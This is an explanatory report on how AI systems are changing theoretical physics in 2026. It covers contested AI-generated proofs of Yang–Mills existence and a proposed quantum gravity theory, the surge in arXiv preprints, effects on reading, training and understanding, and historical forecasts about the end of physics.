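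Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI hasn't solved the existence part either. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the proof does not establish that the theory in infinite spacetime is unique. If a calculated quantity always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the box, then it must approach a definite value along some sequence of larger and larger boxes. But if the values run 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and so on, one choice of boxes gives 0.2 and another gives 0.8. This kind of reasoning, called a compactness argument, shows that at least one limit exists, but not what it is or how many there are.

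In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit quotes Jaffe and Witten, who exclude compactness arguments unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". Woit thinks OpenAI has established nothing comparable to a mass gap. Their wording gives him a good case, though it leaves open how many properties are enough. Jaffe, however, belongs to the group that examined OpenAI's proof and judged that it does settle existence.

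A mass gap would probably help with uniqueness too. If the lightest particle has mass m, the influence of one place on another falls with distance r roughly as e^(−mcr/ħ), so the walls of a large box have little effect deep inside it. Lattice simulations of the strong force without quarks put the lightest particle at about 1.7 GeV. At that mass, the influence falls to about 0.02% over 10⁻¹⁵ metres, slightly more than a proton's radius. Physicists already believe in the gap because of such simulations, but a proof might explain why it is there.

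### What the outside group has released and checked

OpenAI asked David Gross, a co-discoverer of asymptotic freedom, to form a group to examine the results. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) reports that he recruited Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. OpenAI says its models had written a proof for Yang–Mills theory by 9 September and one for QCD, which adds quarks, by 18 September. They finished translating the Yang–Mills proof into Lean on 16 October.

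On 10 November the group said it was satisfied with the Yang–Mills proof and published about a million lines of Lean code. Its members had checked that the formal statement matched the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

They were right to concentrate on the statement, because Lean can't check that. A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI released a solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code and the paper did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

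The group at first kept the written proof private because it wanted to be sure it was correct. Woit objected that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so secrecy only prevented others from challenging it. A panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results also called for immediate publication. About a month after the announcement, the group gave in and released everything it had, as Woit recounts in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

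| Claim | Status by late November | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | Lean code and written proof public; the group accepts the result | Limit not shown to be unique; no mass gap |
| QCD exists | Written proof and a first assessment public | Woit calls the assessment highly incomplete and finds none of QCD's known physics |
| A "unified completion of the Standard Model" exists | Written proof and a first assessment public | Woit calls the assessment highly incomplete; the theory has no Higgs field |

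The last claim concerns a theory based on the symmetry SU(5), which Georgi and Glashow used in 1974. The theory treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and Woit assumes that the proof draws on Craig's lattice result. Even a flawless proof that the theory exists would not show that it describes nature. The theory has no Higgs field, so it can't give particles their masses as the Standard Model does, which makes OpenAI's description very misleading. Adding the simplest Higgs fields would give Georgi and Glashow's theory, which experiments refuted when they found no proton decay.

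Besides OpenAI's work on the problem, Levent Alpoge and Ethan Sussman have posted a manuscript of about a thousand pages on Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions. They also say they have a proof for four dimensions, in tens of thousands of pages that nobody has checked.

### Chandrasekaran's method

Chandrasekaran signed his preprint as a physicist at Stanford University. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he worked with GPT-6 Astra for months and that OpenAI supplied the computing. The work used about 400 million tokens (the words and word fragments that an LLM processes), or roughly 300 million words, to produce a preprint of about 80 pages. Chandrasekaran says the physicist chooses the question, sets the assumptions and judges the answers, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and check arguments.

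The method has six steps:

1. **Choose a region.** Take two flashes of light, one after the other. Light spreads out from the earlier flash along one light cone, and light that will arrive at the later flash closes in along another. The spacetime between the cones is a causal diamond, and the surface where they cross is its corner. Chandrasekaran cuts off the two tips and replaces them with small caps.
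2. **Choose variables.** He describes gravity by a set of rulers and a clock at each point, and by a rule for comparing them between neighbouring points. These variables make it easier to match regions at their boundaries.
3. **Solve the constraints.** Some of Einstein's equations restrict the starting conditions. They are hard to solve across a slice of space, but on a light cone they become simpler equations along each ray.
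4. **Find the reduced phase space.** This is the list of independent quantities that remain, in pairs like position and momentum. They describe the gravitational waves crossing the cones and the position and orientation of the corner.
5. **Turn the quantities into quantum operators.** For a particle's position x and momentum p, this means requiring that xp − px = iħ. Chandrasekaran applies the same kind of rule to each pair.
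6. **Join the regions.** He combines neighbouring diamonds by adding up the contributions of all quantum states on their shared boundary.

Most calculations in quantum gravity start from a fixed spacetime and add small ripples. Here spacetime itself is uncertain, so there is no outside clock. Chandrasekaran uses a distance-like quantity u, measured along a light ray from the cap to the corner. Let R be the square root of the area covered by a thin bundle of rays. In empty space, general relativity gives:

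d²R/du² = −½σ²R

The shear σ measures how much gravitational waves stretch the bundle in one direction and squeeze it in another. Suppose R starts near zero and at first grows at the same rate as u. Without shear, R reaches 1 when u is 1. If ½σ² is always ¼, then R = 2 sin(u/2), which reaches 1 only when u is about 1.05 and never exceeds 2. Stronger waves mean a higher clock reading when the bundle reaches a given area, so a limit on the clock reading also limits the waves.

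The link between waves and the clock is central to Chandrasekaran's proposal. In a two-dimensional toy model, he finds infinitely many states in a diamond of limited size, because matter there can vary without affecting the clock. In four dimensions, he uses the link to argue that the number of states is finite.

The basic approach is not new. *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, which appeared in July 2026, applies quantum theory to similar data on surfaces that follow light rays. It does so perturbatively, meaning through small corrections, whereas Chandrasekaran claims to treat gravity of any strength.

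### What the preprint claims to recover

The most striking claim concerns infinities. Chandrasekaran calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear on a light cone, and gets a finite answer. If he first expands the calculation in powers of Newton's constant G, as physicists usually do, the answer is infinite. A simpler integral, not taken from the preprint, shows how this can happen:

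∫₁^∞ dk/[k(1 + Gk²)] = ½ ln(1 + 1/G)

The result is finite for any positive G. But the first term of an expansion in G is the integral of 1/k, which is infinite. The expansion fails because Gk² becomes large at high k, however small G is. The difficulty for a theory of gravity is showing that nature requires a factor like 1 + Gk², since anyone can insert one by hand to get a finite answer.

Chandrasekaran also claims that areas come in discrete steps, and that the theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies, along with the first quantum corrections. He derives the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, which says that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its horizon area in Planck units. Entropy here measures how many hidden states the black hole could be in.

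Chandrasekaran also obtains a small correction to that formula for large black holes, which agrees with one Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. Sen's correction depends only on massless particles such as the graviton, so any theory that reduces to general relativity should give the same number. Sen noted in 2012 that the existing result from loop quantum gravity seemed to disagree. The agreement is a useful check on Chandrasekaran's theory, but it doesn't distinguish the theory from others with the right low-energy limit.

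### What it assumes

The theory covers only spacetime without matter. According to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, the argument that any states exist inside the diamond includes a step that Chandrasekaran describes in a footnote as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved.

The Russian technology site iXBT summarises a more technical critique in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026). It makes three main points:

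- General relativity doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Chandrasekaran takes this symmetry as an axiom of the quantum theory but doesn't show that his construction obeys it.
- He does not prove that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms.
- He solves the constraints classically before introducing quantum mechanics, and doesn't show that this leads to only one quantum theory.

The point about coordinates is the most serious, because Chandrasekaran derives the finite number of states from the symmetry, and the discrete areas from that. If the construction breaks the symmetry, neither derivation works. The complaint about axioms resembles the main difficulty in the Yang–Mills problem, which is constructing a theory that satisfies the axioms.

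The last objection is a common one in quantum physics. In classical physics the order of the factors in x²p² doesn't matter, but the quantum operators ½(x²p² + p²x²) and xp²x differ by ħ². A single classical expression can therefore lead to several quantum theories. Chandrasekaran uses a standard rule for choosing the order, but he would need to show that other rules give the same physics, or give a reason to prefer his.

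He does answer the worry that cutting off the tips of a diamond discards whatever happens at the smallest scales, pointing out that a second, overlapping diamond can cover the missing part.

### How physicists responded

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote on Substack that the preprint is nowhere near a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He also had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than ten problems, which is weak evidence until someone confirms them. Oppenheim's objections aren't wrong just because he has a rival theory, but they need careful checking. In his theory, spacetime is not quantum and affects quantum matter partly at random.

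Woit dismissed the preprint as "worthless slop" in the comments on his blog. When a reader replied that it was clearly written and explained its ideas in the introduction, Woit answered that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail. He also distrusts OpenAI because of the Yang–Mills announcement. Most such claims fail, so his scepticism is a sensible starting point, but he didn't identify an error. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained more specifically that the preprint contains no testable hypothesis and overlaps with ideas that others had already published or posted.

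Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was more favourable. He pointed out that the preprint contains an enormous amount of work, which would have taken years before AI and now apparently takes months. He could be right about the speed even if the theory is wrong. Xataka's writer also thought the work looked notable, pending review by experts. Sam Altman praised Chandrasekaran's courage and confidence, but Altman heads OpenAI, which employs Chandrasekaran and paid for the computing.

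### Checking a proof and testing a theory

The Yang–Mills proof addressed a well-defined problem. The physicist Vishnu Jejjala, quoted by Head Topics, points out that the theory was already known, a strategy existed, and a computer could verify the answer line by line. In quantum gravity, physicists still have to choose the right principles, and they have no agreed statement to prove.

Mathematicians could test Chandrasekaran's proposal without an experiment by trying to prove in Lean that his construction respects the symmetry of general relativity. If it doesn't, the theory fails in its present form. If it does, the theory is a consistent candidate, but it could still be false, as the SU(5) theory was.

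To go further, Chandrasekaran needs a prediction that an observation could contradict. Science 2.0 distinguishes between explaining a result that physicists already know, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit, and predicting a new one, as he did with the bending of starlight. Chandrasekaran's main results are mostly of the first kind, and some agree only with other theories. For example, nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far too cold for astronomers to detect its radiation. The detailed claim about discrete areas is new, but the discreteness would show up directly only near the Planck scale, which no foreseeable experiment can reach.

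The proposed laboratory test of whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses is more practical. Oppenheim's theory implies that gravity can't. String theory, loop quantum gravity and Chandrasekaran's theory should all imply that it can, although Chandrasekaran would first have to add matter to his. If experimenters saw the entanglement, they would rule out Oppenheim's theory but would have no new reason to prefer Chandrasekaran's to the other two.

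## What faster output has done to understanding among physicists

Theoretical physicists posted about 30% more papers in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, probably because of AI. Many physicists say they can't keep up with the reading, and some worry that students will no longer learn physics by calculating. It is harder to tell whether physicists now understand their subject better or worse, because paper counts don't measure understanding and people often misjudge their own.

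### The surge in preprints

Physicists usually post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal reviews it. The archive's section for high-energy theory, hep-th, covers quantum fields, string theory and much of quantum gravity. According to Understanding AI, hep-th received about 30% more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous two decades, its largest annual rise was 8%.

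Peter Woit's counts from arXiv's records are consistent with this and show growth speeding up during the year. The first two rows below come from his *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) and the other two from his *HEP-TH and AI* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Rise over the same period in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 1 February | 13% (544 to 617 papers) |
| 1 to 15 February | 13% (276 to 311 papers) |
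| Three months in the middle of the year | About a third |
| August | 49% |

If growth stayed at 13% until the end of April, it must have averaged about 40% from May to October to reach 30% overall. A commenter on Woit's second post mentions an analysis that puts the start of the faster growth between April and May.

In February Woit briefly thought that submissions had nearly doubled, because he had searched by the date of each paper's latest revision. If a physicist posted a paper in January 2025 and revised it in June, the search counted it under June instead of January. Papers from January 2026 had not had time to be revised in a later month, so that month's count looked unusually high. A reader spotted the mistake, and correcting it cut the rise for January from 73% to 13%.

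Submissions to arXiv as a whole are growing as fast as those to hep-th. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* puts the rise for January to September 2026 at 30% for both. arXiv's own totals, given by Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, are 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the second doubling took two years, compared with eight for the first. But the whole archive was already growing quickly before 2026. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives 26,646 papers for September 2025, 30% more than a year earlier. A 30% rise is a much sharper break with the past for hep-th.

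On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The main evidence that AI caused the surge in hep-th papers is its timing. Boboris names AI tools as one cause of the overall rise, but Woit found relatively few hep-th papers that openly relied on AI. Commenting on Woit's February post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder warned that changes in arXiv's rules and the number of scientists also affect the counts. But the number of scientists changes too slowly to explain a jump of this size within months, and arXiv has recently been tightening its rules, which should lower the count.

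CERN Courier (2026) reports that, under one of the stricter rules, authors risk a year's suspension if their paper contains unmistakable signs of unchecked LLM output, such as references to papers that don't exist. The rule can catch authors who haven't read their own paper, but not those who submit a correct paper they don't understand.

### Reading and judging the papers

Matthew Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but the science is probably solid. Nobody knows whether it is, because nobody has time to read all the papers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Understanding AI that the situation is like an endless buffet, where people can digest only so much however good the food is.

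Even before the surge, hardly anyone read everything. Skimming the 617 papers of January 2026 for ten minutes each would have taken more than 100 hours. Physicists chose what to read by the author's name, the abstract and their colleagues' recommendations. They could also assume that the author had thought the question worth several weeks or months of work. That assumption is no longer safe, and it was probably a more useful filter than people realised.

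The physicist Kevin Zhou described the effect in a comment on Woit's February post. Zhou follows particle phenomenology, which connects theories to experiments, and he tries to skim every paper in his small specialty. During 2025 the number of obviously AI-generated papers there rose from about one a month to one a week. These papers began to explain more coherently why their new idea mattered, but the logic was still missing where the idea needed justification. He also noticed more papers that applied a known technique to another dataset, and his journal club struggled to find anything worth discussing. This is one person's impression of one specialty, from before the strongest models of 2026 came out. Papers written with those models are probably harder to dismiss at a glance.

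Zhou has met senior physicists who say they no longer read arXiv. Aron Wall of Syracuse University, who consults for Anthropic, told Understanding AI that he usually hears about papers from other people and doesn't need to know about the rest. This works well for Wall because his colleagues know what interests him, but an unknown student with a good idea would struggle to get noticed this way. Physicists overlooked even Weinberg's electroweak paper when there was far less to read.

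Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study, is more relaxed about the volume, which he finds hard to process but thinks physicists will learn to handle. AI could help sort papers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by RMF24, says he can't get through each day's new papers without AI tools that pick out the best ones. But such tools may prefer conventional work. Shalyt and colleagues argue that developers train LLMs towards the plausible consensus, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong by the standards of the consensus it will replace.

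### How physicists now work

Several prominent theorists use AI every day. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and Maldacena acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year. Andreas Karch, of the University of Texas at Austin, runs AI agents around the clock. He wrote one of the faulty answers that GPT-6 Astra exposed in TheoPhysEval. He now gives Astra one of his old papers to check each day, and it comments on nearly every one.

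Schwartz goes further. During an interview in October, he counted 20 sessions running on his computer, each with 10 to 20 agents working on a different problem. Nobody could closely follow the calculations of at least 200 agents. Anthropic gives Schwartz his computing and OpenAI gives Karch an expensive subscription, so their habits show how physicists work with almost unlimited AI, which most can't afford.

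Emil Martinec, a string theorist, describes a slower method in a comment on *HEP-TH and AI*. He asks Claude to read the background, restate the task in its own words and draw up a plan. He then corrects the plan and checks the work in stages. He says that Claude is tremendously useful for numerical work but has "zero physical intuition", and half-jokes that it makes mistakes ten times faster than he can. He values that speed because it lets him try many possibilities and pursue the best. AI does more of the calculating, but the method depends on Martinec already understanding the problem.

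Other physicists had little calculation to hand over to AI. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that nearly all the work in his area is deciding what to do, and that he is about 95% done before he has a calculation to perform. If that figure is literally a share of his time, then by the bottleneck formula even an AI that calculated instantly would speed him up by only about 5% (1/0.95). Harlow finds LLMs more useful for learning about distant parts of physics and borrowing ideas from those areas. That could increase his understanding without increasing his output much.

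### Training new physicists

Students have traditionally started with calculations, partly because they can do them before they have ideas of their own. Karch thinks they absorb the concepts by working through enough problems, and he doesn't know how they will learn those concepts if AI does the routine work. A Turkish physicist reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours, work that had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. He presumably learned a lot of physics in that year, and a student who received the same result in 10 hours would not have.

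The worry about training students is more serious than the one about reading. Established physicists already know which calculations to do and what the answers mean, and they can keep using that skill while agents do the algebra. Students still have to acquire it, and nobody has shown that supervising an agent teaches it as well as doing the calculations does.

Suvrat Raju, who helped run TheoPhysEval, says calculations also help professors decide which students have talent. He has stopped taking new PhD students until he has a better idea of what their futures might look like.

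Karch has also noticed that people are becoming more secretive. Anyone who hears a promising idea can now ask an AI agent to work it out before the person who suggested it does. If physicists stop discussing unfinished ideas, they will lose one of the main ways they come to understand things. For example, Feynman's argument about beads on a rod reached the other experts on gravitational waves because they were all arguing in the same room.

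### Predictions without explanations

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI in physics is moving away from understanding. Early programs such as BACON and Eureqa produced formulas people could read. The most celebrated recent systems only predict. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and GraphCast forecasts the weather, but neither gives scientists a law. Human physics developed in the opposite direction, from prediction to principles.

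To show what is missing, they sort discoveries into three categories, which they admit can overlap.

| Category | What is new | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | The transistor | Protein and weather prediction |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model | LLM formulas for scattering amplitudes |
| C | A principle or mathematical framework | General relativity | None so far |

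A system that only predicts has an important drawback, according to the philosopher Mario Bunge. Nobody can refute it, because it makes no claim about how the world works. If its predictions fail, its developers just retrain it. Mercury's orbit shows what physicists could lose. A neural network trained on two centuries of Mercury's positions would have learned the orbit's extra drift along with the rest of the planet's motion. Its forecasts would have been excellent, but nobody would have known there was anything to explain. The drift became a puzzle only because astronomers had Newton's theory to compare it with.

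The trend is less convincing for fundamental physics, which does not include proteins or weather. Most of the important AI-assisted results of 2026, such as the gluon formula, are explicit, and Shalyt and colleagues themselves place the LLM amplitude formulas in category B. They also say the reversal is not a general law and reflects what developers have chosen to build.

They suggest that the two kinds of subject might differ because simple laws tend to exist where events at one scale hardly depend on the details at another. Without that separation, an accurate prediction may be the best anyone can get. Wilson's work on renormalisation showed that particle physics largely has this separation, so physicists have good reason to keep looking for explicit laws there.

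Explicit results can still be hard to understand. Anthropic's Fable found an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. The construction made little sense to people at first. They came to understand it through later work that analysed it, restated it in geometric terms, and generalised it.

### Can AI improve understanding?

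Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, who imagined an oracle for particle physics, also described three ways AI could contribute to understanding. It could work like a microscope, using simulations to reveal things experiments can't. It could produce surprising results that give people new ideas, as an AI-designed gravitational-wave detector did for Rana Adhikari. Or it could understand something itself and explain it to people.

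For the last possibility, they proposed a test based on de Regt's criterion. A human or AI teacher explains a theory and its typical consequences to a human student. A referee then questions them separately. If both give equally good, nontrivial explanations in a range of situations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. One weakness is that a brilliant student might fill gaps in a poor explanation. But the test has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, because an AI system can pass only if a person comes to understand the theory too.

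The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett are more pessimistic. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they warn that scientists could produce more while understanding less. Scientists who rely on an AI system may mistake its knowledge for their own. They may also believe they are exploring every promising idea when they are exploring only those that suit the system. And they may treat the system as neutral, although its training data and its makers' choices favour some views over others.

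Some evidence from physics supports the worry about narrowing. The gluon and cosmic string problems suited the tools unusually well, and Zhou complained about a growing number of routine papers. The worry about overconfidence is harder to assess, because AI can also expose people's mistakes, as it did for Karch. Messeri and Crockett wrote before physicists had agents like today's, so their paper is a warning based on psychology and the study of science, not an observation of what has happened in physics.

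Krippendorf and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect automatic checking to leave physicists more time for interpretation and creativity, and some physicists will probably use the time that way. But physicists need publications to get jobs, and Boboris reports a sharp rise in the number of papers each author submits, so many seem to be using at least part of the saved time to write more.

In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) compare AI to the telescope and argue that calculators and computer algebra raised the level of mathematics. They say future systems must explain their insights and coach researchers who are new to a subject. The comparison with calculators is limited because an agent, unlike a calculator, chooses the next step of an argument. Coaching is a better reason for optimism. Harlow already uses LLMs roughly this way, and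 a student could ask one to explain why each step of a calculation works.

### Correct proofs that nobody has followed

Lean can establish that a proof is correct without anyone reading it, but not that the formal statement expresses the intended physics.

Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a particle's kinetic energy, ½mv². Someone defines a particle as having a positive mass m and a velocity v, and Lean confirms that the energy can never be negative. If they had mistakenly typed v⁴ instead of v², the formula would not have given the kinetic energy, but Lean would still have confirmed a valid proof, because ½mv⁴ is never negative either.

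Formalising an argument can improve understanding, because authors have to state every assumption. Burtsev and colleagues recount that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, found a subtle gap in one of his own papers this way. Krippendorf and colleagues give an example from particle physics. A widely cited 2006 paper stated a condition for the stability of a theory with two sets of Higgs fields, and formalisation showed that the condition missed some borderline cases.

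Tao benefited because he could follow what had gone wrong. Agents now write huge collections of Lean code. People have checked almost none of it, and Krippendorf and colleagues say the code can be hard for people to read. The group that accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof didn't claim to understand it fully. Buzzard makes a similar complaint about AI-written mathematics papers. He says people need to understand the papers as well as know they are correct, and AI is sometimes very bad at explaining.

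Until now, physicists usually had to follow an argument to check it. Brézin, for example, overcame his doubts about Wilson's account of renormalisation by working through it. If a computer had certified Wilson's mathematics in 1972, Brézin would have known it was consistent but would have had less reason to find out why.

Some projects are adapting. Physlib, a shared library of formalised physics, requires careful review for its main collection and has a separate section with lighter checks. According to RMF24, a new site, Hexagon, collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that people still need to verify and understand. People can also simplify a difficult result after seeing it. Witten's paper on chiral fermions, for example, probably taught physicists more than Craig's much longer proof. But there will be far more long AI-assisted proofs than people like Witten to simplify them.

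### Might people be unable to understand a final theory?

In a March talk to the American Physical Society in Denver, Schwartz suggested that people may be incapable of understanding a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). He argued that machines can hold more information in memory, handle more complicated equations and visualise spaces with more dimensions than people can. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that people are still the ones who ask them. Schwartz could accept this and still doubt that people would understand the answers.

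The advantages Schwartz lists matter more for calculating than for understanding. Nobody can keep in mind all the diagrams in the five-loop correction to the electron's magnetic moment, but physicists can explain why that correction is tiny. Each extra loop brings in another factor of a small number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. The comparison with cats is also weak, because an AI system could at least try to explain a theory to a physicist, while nobody can explain chess to a cat. A final theory would have to agree with general relativity and the Standard Model wherever experiments have confirmed them, so people would understand some of its consequences from the start.

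Schwartz could still be right, since nothing guarantees that the deepest theory allows such shortcuts. Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics they can share with each other but can't explain to people. Trying to understand it might then only slow research down. They point out that such a discovery would be hard even to recognise. In most of physics, scientists could trust a theory they didn't understand if its predictions kept coming true. In quantum gravity, they may have no testable predictions, so they would have to judge the theory by its principles and consistency, which requires somebody to understand the principles.

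### How to measure the change

To measure how well physicists understand a theory, researchers would have to ask them to use it without AI. Asking physicists to rate their own understanding wouldn't work, because someone with an illusion of understanding would also answer confidently.

Researchers could pick hep-th papers at random and ask their authors what would happen to the result if, for example, the particle were twice as heavy or one assumption failed. An author who understands the paper should be able to say roughly what changes without redoing the calculation. Researchers could then compare authors who used AI heavily with others who posted similar papers in the same month. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups might have differed before they ever used AI.

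Students would be easier to test. A university that kept past students' exam answers could give new students the same qualitative questions and compare the results. With one question per student, researchers would need about 350 students in each group to reliably detect a fall in correct answers from 70% to 60%. With twenty questions per student, a few dozen in each group might be enough.

Fleming and colleagues propose that particle theorists pool records of their work with agents, including the agents' failures and the corrections people made. These records could provide another measure of understanding. If corrections became rarer, the agents might have improved, or the physicists might have stopped paying attention. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting known errors and recording how many the physicists caught.

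The arXiv counts and the interviews in Understanding AI contain no measurements like these. They show that physicists are writing more and that many worry about reading and training. The effect on training will also take years to appear. Most students who began a PhD in autumn 2026 will finish around 2031, and until then their supervisors, who learned by calculating, can still catch many of their mistakes.

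## Forecasts about the end of physics and about AI physicists

Several physicists have expected the basic laws to be complete soon, and all have been wrong so far. Forecasts that computers will replace theorists go back at least to 1980. Those forecasts haven't come true either, but computers now do much of the calculating, as some people predicted.

### Michelson's decimal places

In an address at the University of Chicago on 2 July 1894, printed as *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, Albert Michelson said it "seems probable that most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established". He is often quoted as saying that physics was finished, but he had first warned that "it is never safe to affirm" that physics has no more marvels in store. He attributed the famous line about looking for future truths "in the sixth place of decimals" to an unnamed "eminent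 physicist".

Michelson dropped the warning in a 1903 book, where he wrote that physicists had already discovered all the more important laws and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". This version was bolder than the earlier one, and it was also worse because Planck had already published his idea of energy packets in 1900. Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

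Neither statement had a deadline, but we can still check the reasoning. Michelson expected precise measurements to reveal new facts and leave the basic laws standing, and one of his examples was the discovery of Neptune from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus. But a discrepancy in Mercury's motion, well past the sixth decimal place, counted against Newton's law of gravity. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, and the unexplained 43 seconds of arc in that time are less than a ten-millionth of the angle it covers.

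### Hawking's 50-50 chance

In his inaugural lecture as Lucasian Professor at Cambridge on 29 April 1980, Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete, consistent and unified theory of all the forces in the not-too-distant future, "say, by the end of the century". The text is in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (Hawking, 1994).

The odds come from *The Theory of Everything*, a talk Hawking gave in Toronto on 27 April 1998, and do not appear in the printed lecture. In the talk he recalled giving a 50-50 chance of finding a complete theory within twenty years, and admitted that physicists would miss that deadline. He then said, "That is still my estimate, but the 20 years begins now." He promised to come back in 2018 to report the result, but he died that March, about six weeks before the new deadline, and there was still no complete theory.

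Hawking had abandoned the forecast long before then. In *Godel and the End of Physics* (2002), he doubted that a finite number of statements could ever capture the laws of the universe. He compared this with Gödel's theorem, which says that no finite system of axioms can prove every result in mathematics.

Hawking's candidate in 1980 was N = 8 supergravity, an extension of general relativity that relates matter particles to force carriers. He thought crucial calculations within a few years might rule it out. According to his 2002 account, physicists lost confidence in 1985 that the theory's infinities would cancel, though nobody had shown that they didn't. They estimated that the calculation would take a good graduate student 300 years. An AI agent might make that kind of calculation practical. In this case, the result would have settled whether the theory was consistent, but not whether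 it was true.

The same lecture contains a forecast that came true. Hawking said most physicists were confident that new accelerators would confirm the electroweak theory, and CERN found the W and Z particles three years later. Physicists already had a definite theory that predicted these particles, and a machine that could make them was on the way.

Hawking also quoted Max Born as telling visitors to Göttingen in the late 1920s that "physics, as we know it, will be over in six months". He gave no source and was speaking about fifty years later, so the quotation is weak evidence of what Born said. Hawking's explanation is that Dirac had just found his equation for the electron, and people expected a similar one for the proton. The discovery of the neutron and of nuclear forces ended that hope.

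Hawking ended the lecture by saying that if computers kept developing rapidly, they might well end up doing all of theoretical physics themselves. He concluded that "maybe the end is in sight for theoretical physicists, if not for theoretical physics". The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald misquotes him as saying the end might not be in sight for theoretical physics, though his whole lecture had argued that it might be. He expected the remaining problems to occupy theorists for about twenty years and warned that theorists might not have much longer than that. If we read this as a forecast that computers would take over soon after 2000, it was wrong.

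### Bets on unified theories and new particles

In 2002 the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that "by 2020, no one will have won a Nobel Prize" for string theory or any other unified theory of all the forces. Horgan (2019), in *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet*, reprints both men's original arguments. Horgan relied on the Nobel committee's insistence on experimental proof. Kaku listed several ways in which indirect evidence might turn up:

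- The LHC might make the extra particles that string theorists expected. It hasn't.
- Detectors might record gravitational waves from colliding black holes within the decade and reveal a quantum correction to Einstein's theory. LIGO detected such waves in 2015, and they agreed with Einstein.
- NASA planned to put three detectors in space within twenty years. No such detector has flown.

Kaku also thought someone might solve string theory with mathematics alone. He said progress had stalled because "no one on this planet is smart enough to solve this theory". If he was right about the obstacle, a more intelligent machine could make a large difference to string theory.

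Horgan won when the 2019 prize went to work in astronomy and cosmology, and the Nature Conservancy received the $2,000. The physicist Lee Smolin had considered taking the other side but withdrew, partly because he objected to using the Nobel Prize as the measure. His objection was reasonable. Physicists now usually wait more than twenty years for the prize, and this bet ran for about eighteen, so even a correct theory published the day after the bet was made would probably have missed the deadline.

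In October 2025, 69 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave an 11.7% chance that a Nobel Prize in Physics would be awarded for work in string theory before 2050 (*Will there be a Nobel Prize in Physics awarded for work in*, 2020).

Other bets concerned supersymmetry, the idea that every known particle has a partner, usually a much heavier one. In 1981 Edward Witten argued that partners only slightly heavier than the Higgs boson could explain why its mass is so far below the Planck energy. Wolchover (2026) notes in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* that the LHC should have had enough energy to make these partners.

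Physicists at a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000 bet on whether the LHC would find supersymmetry by 2010. The collider was late, so in 2011 the winners offered five more years, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016). Anyone could switch sides, but few did. Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) reports 20 signatures for "Yes" and 24 for "No" on the extended bet. No supersymmetric particles had been found by the deadline in June 2016, so each loser owed a bottle of cognac worth at least $100.

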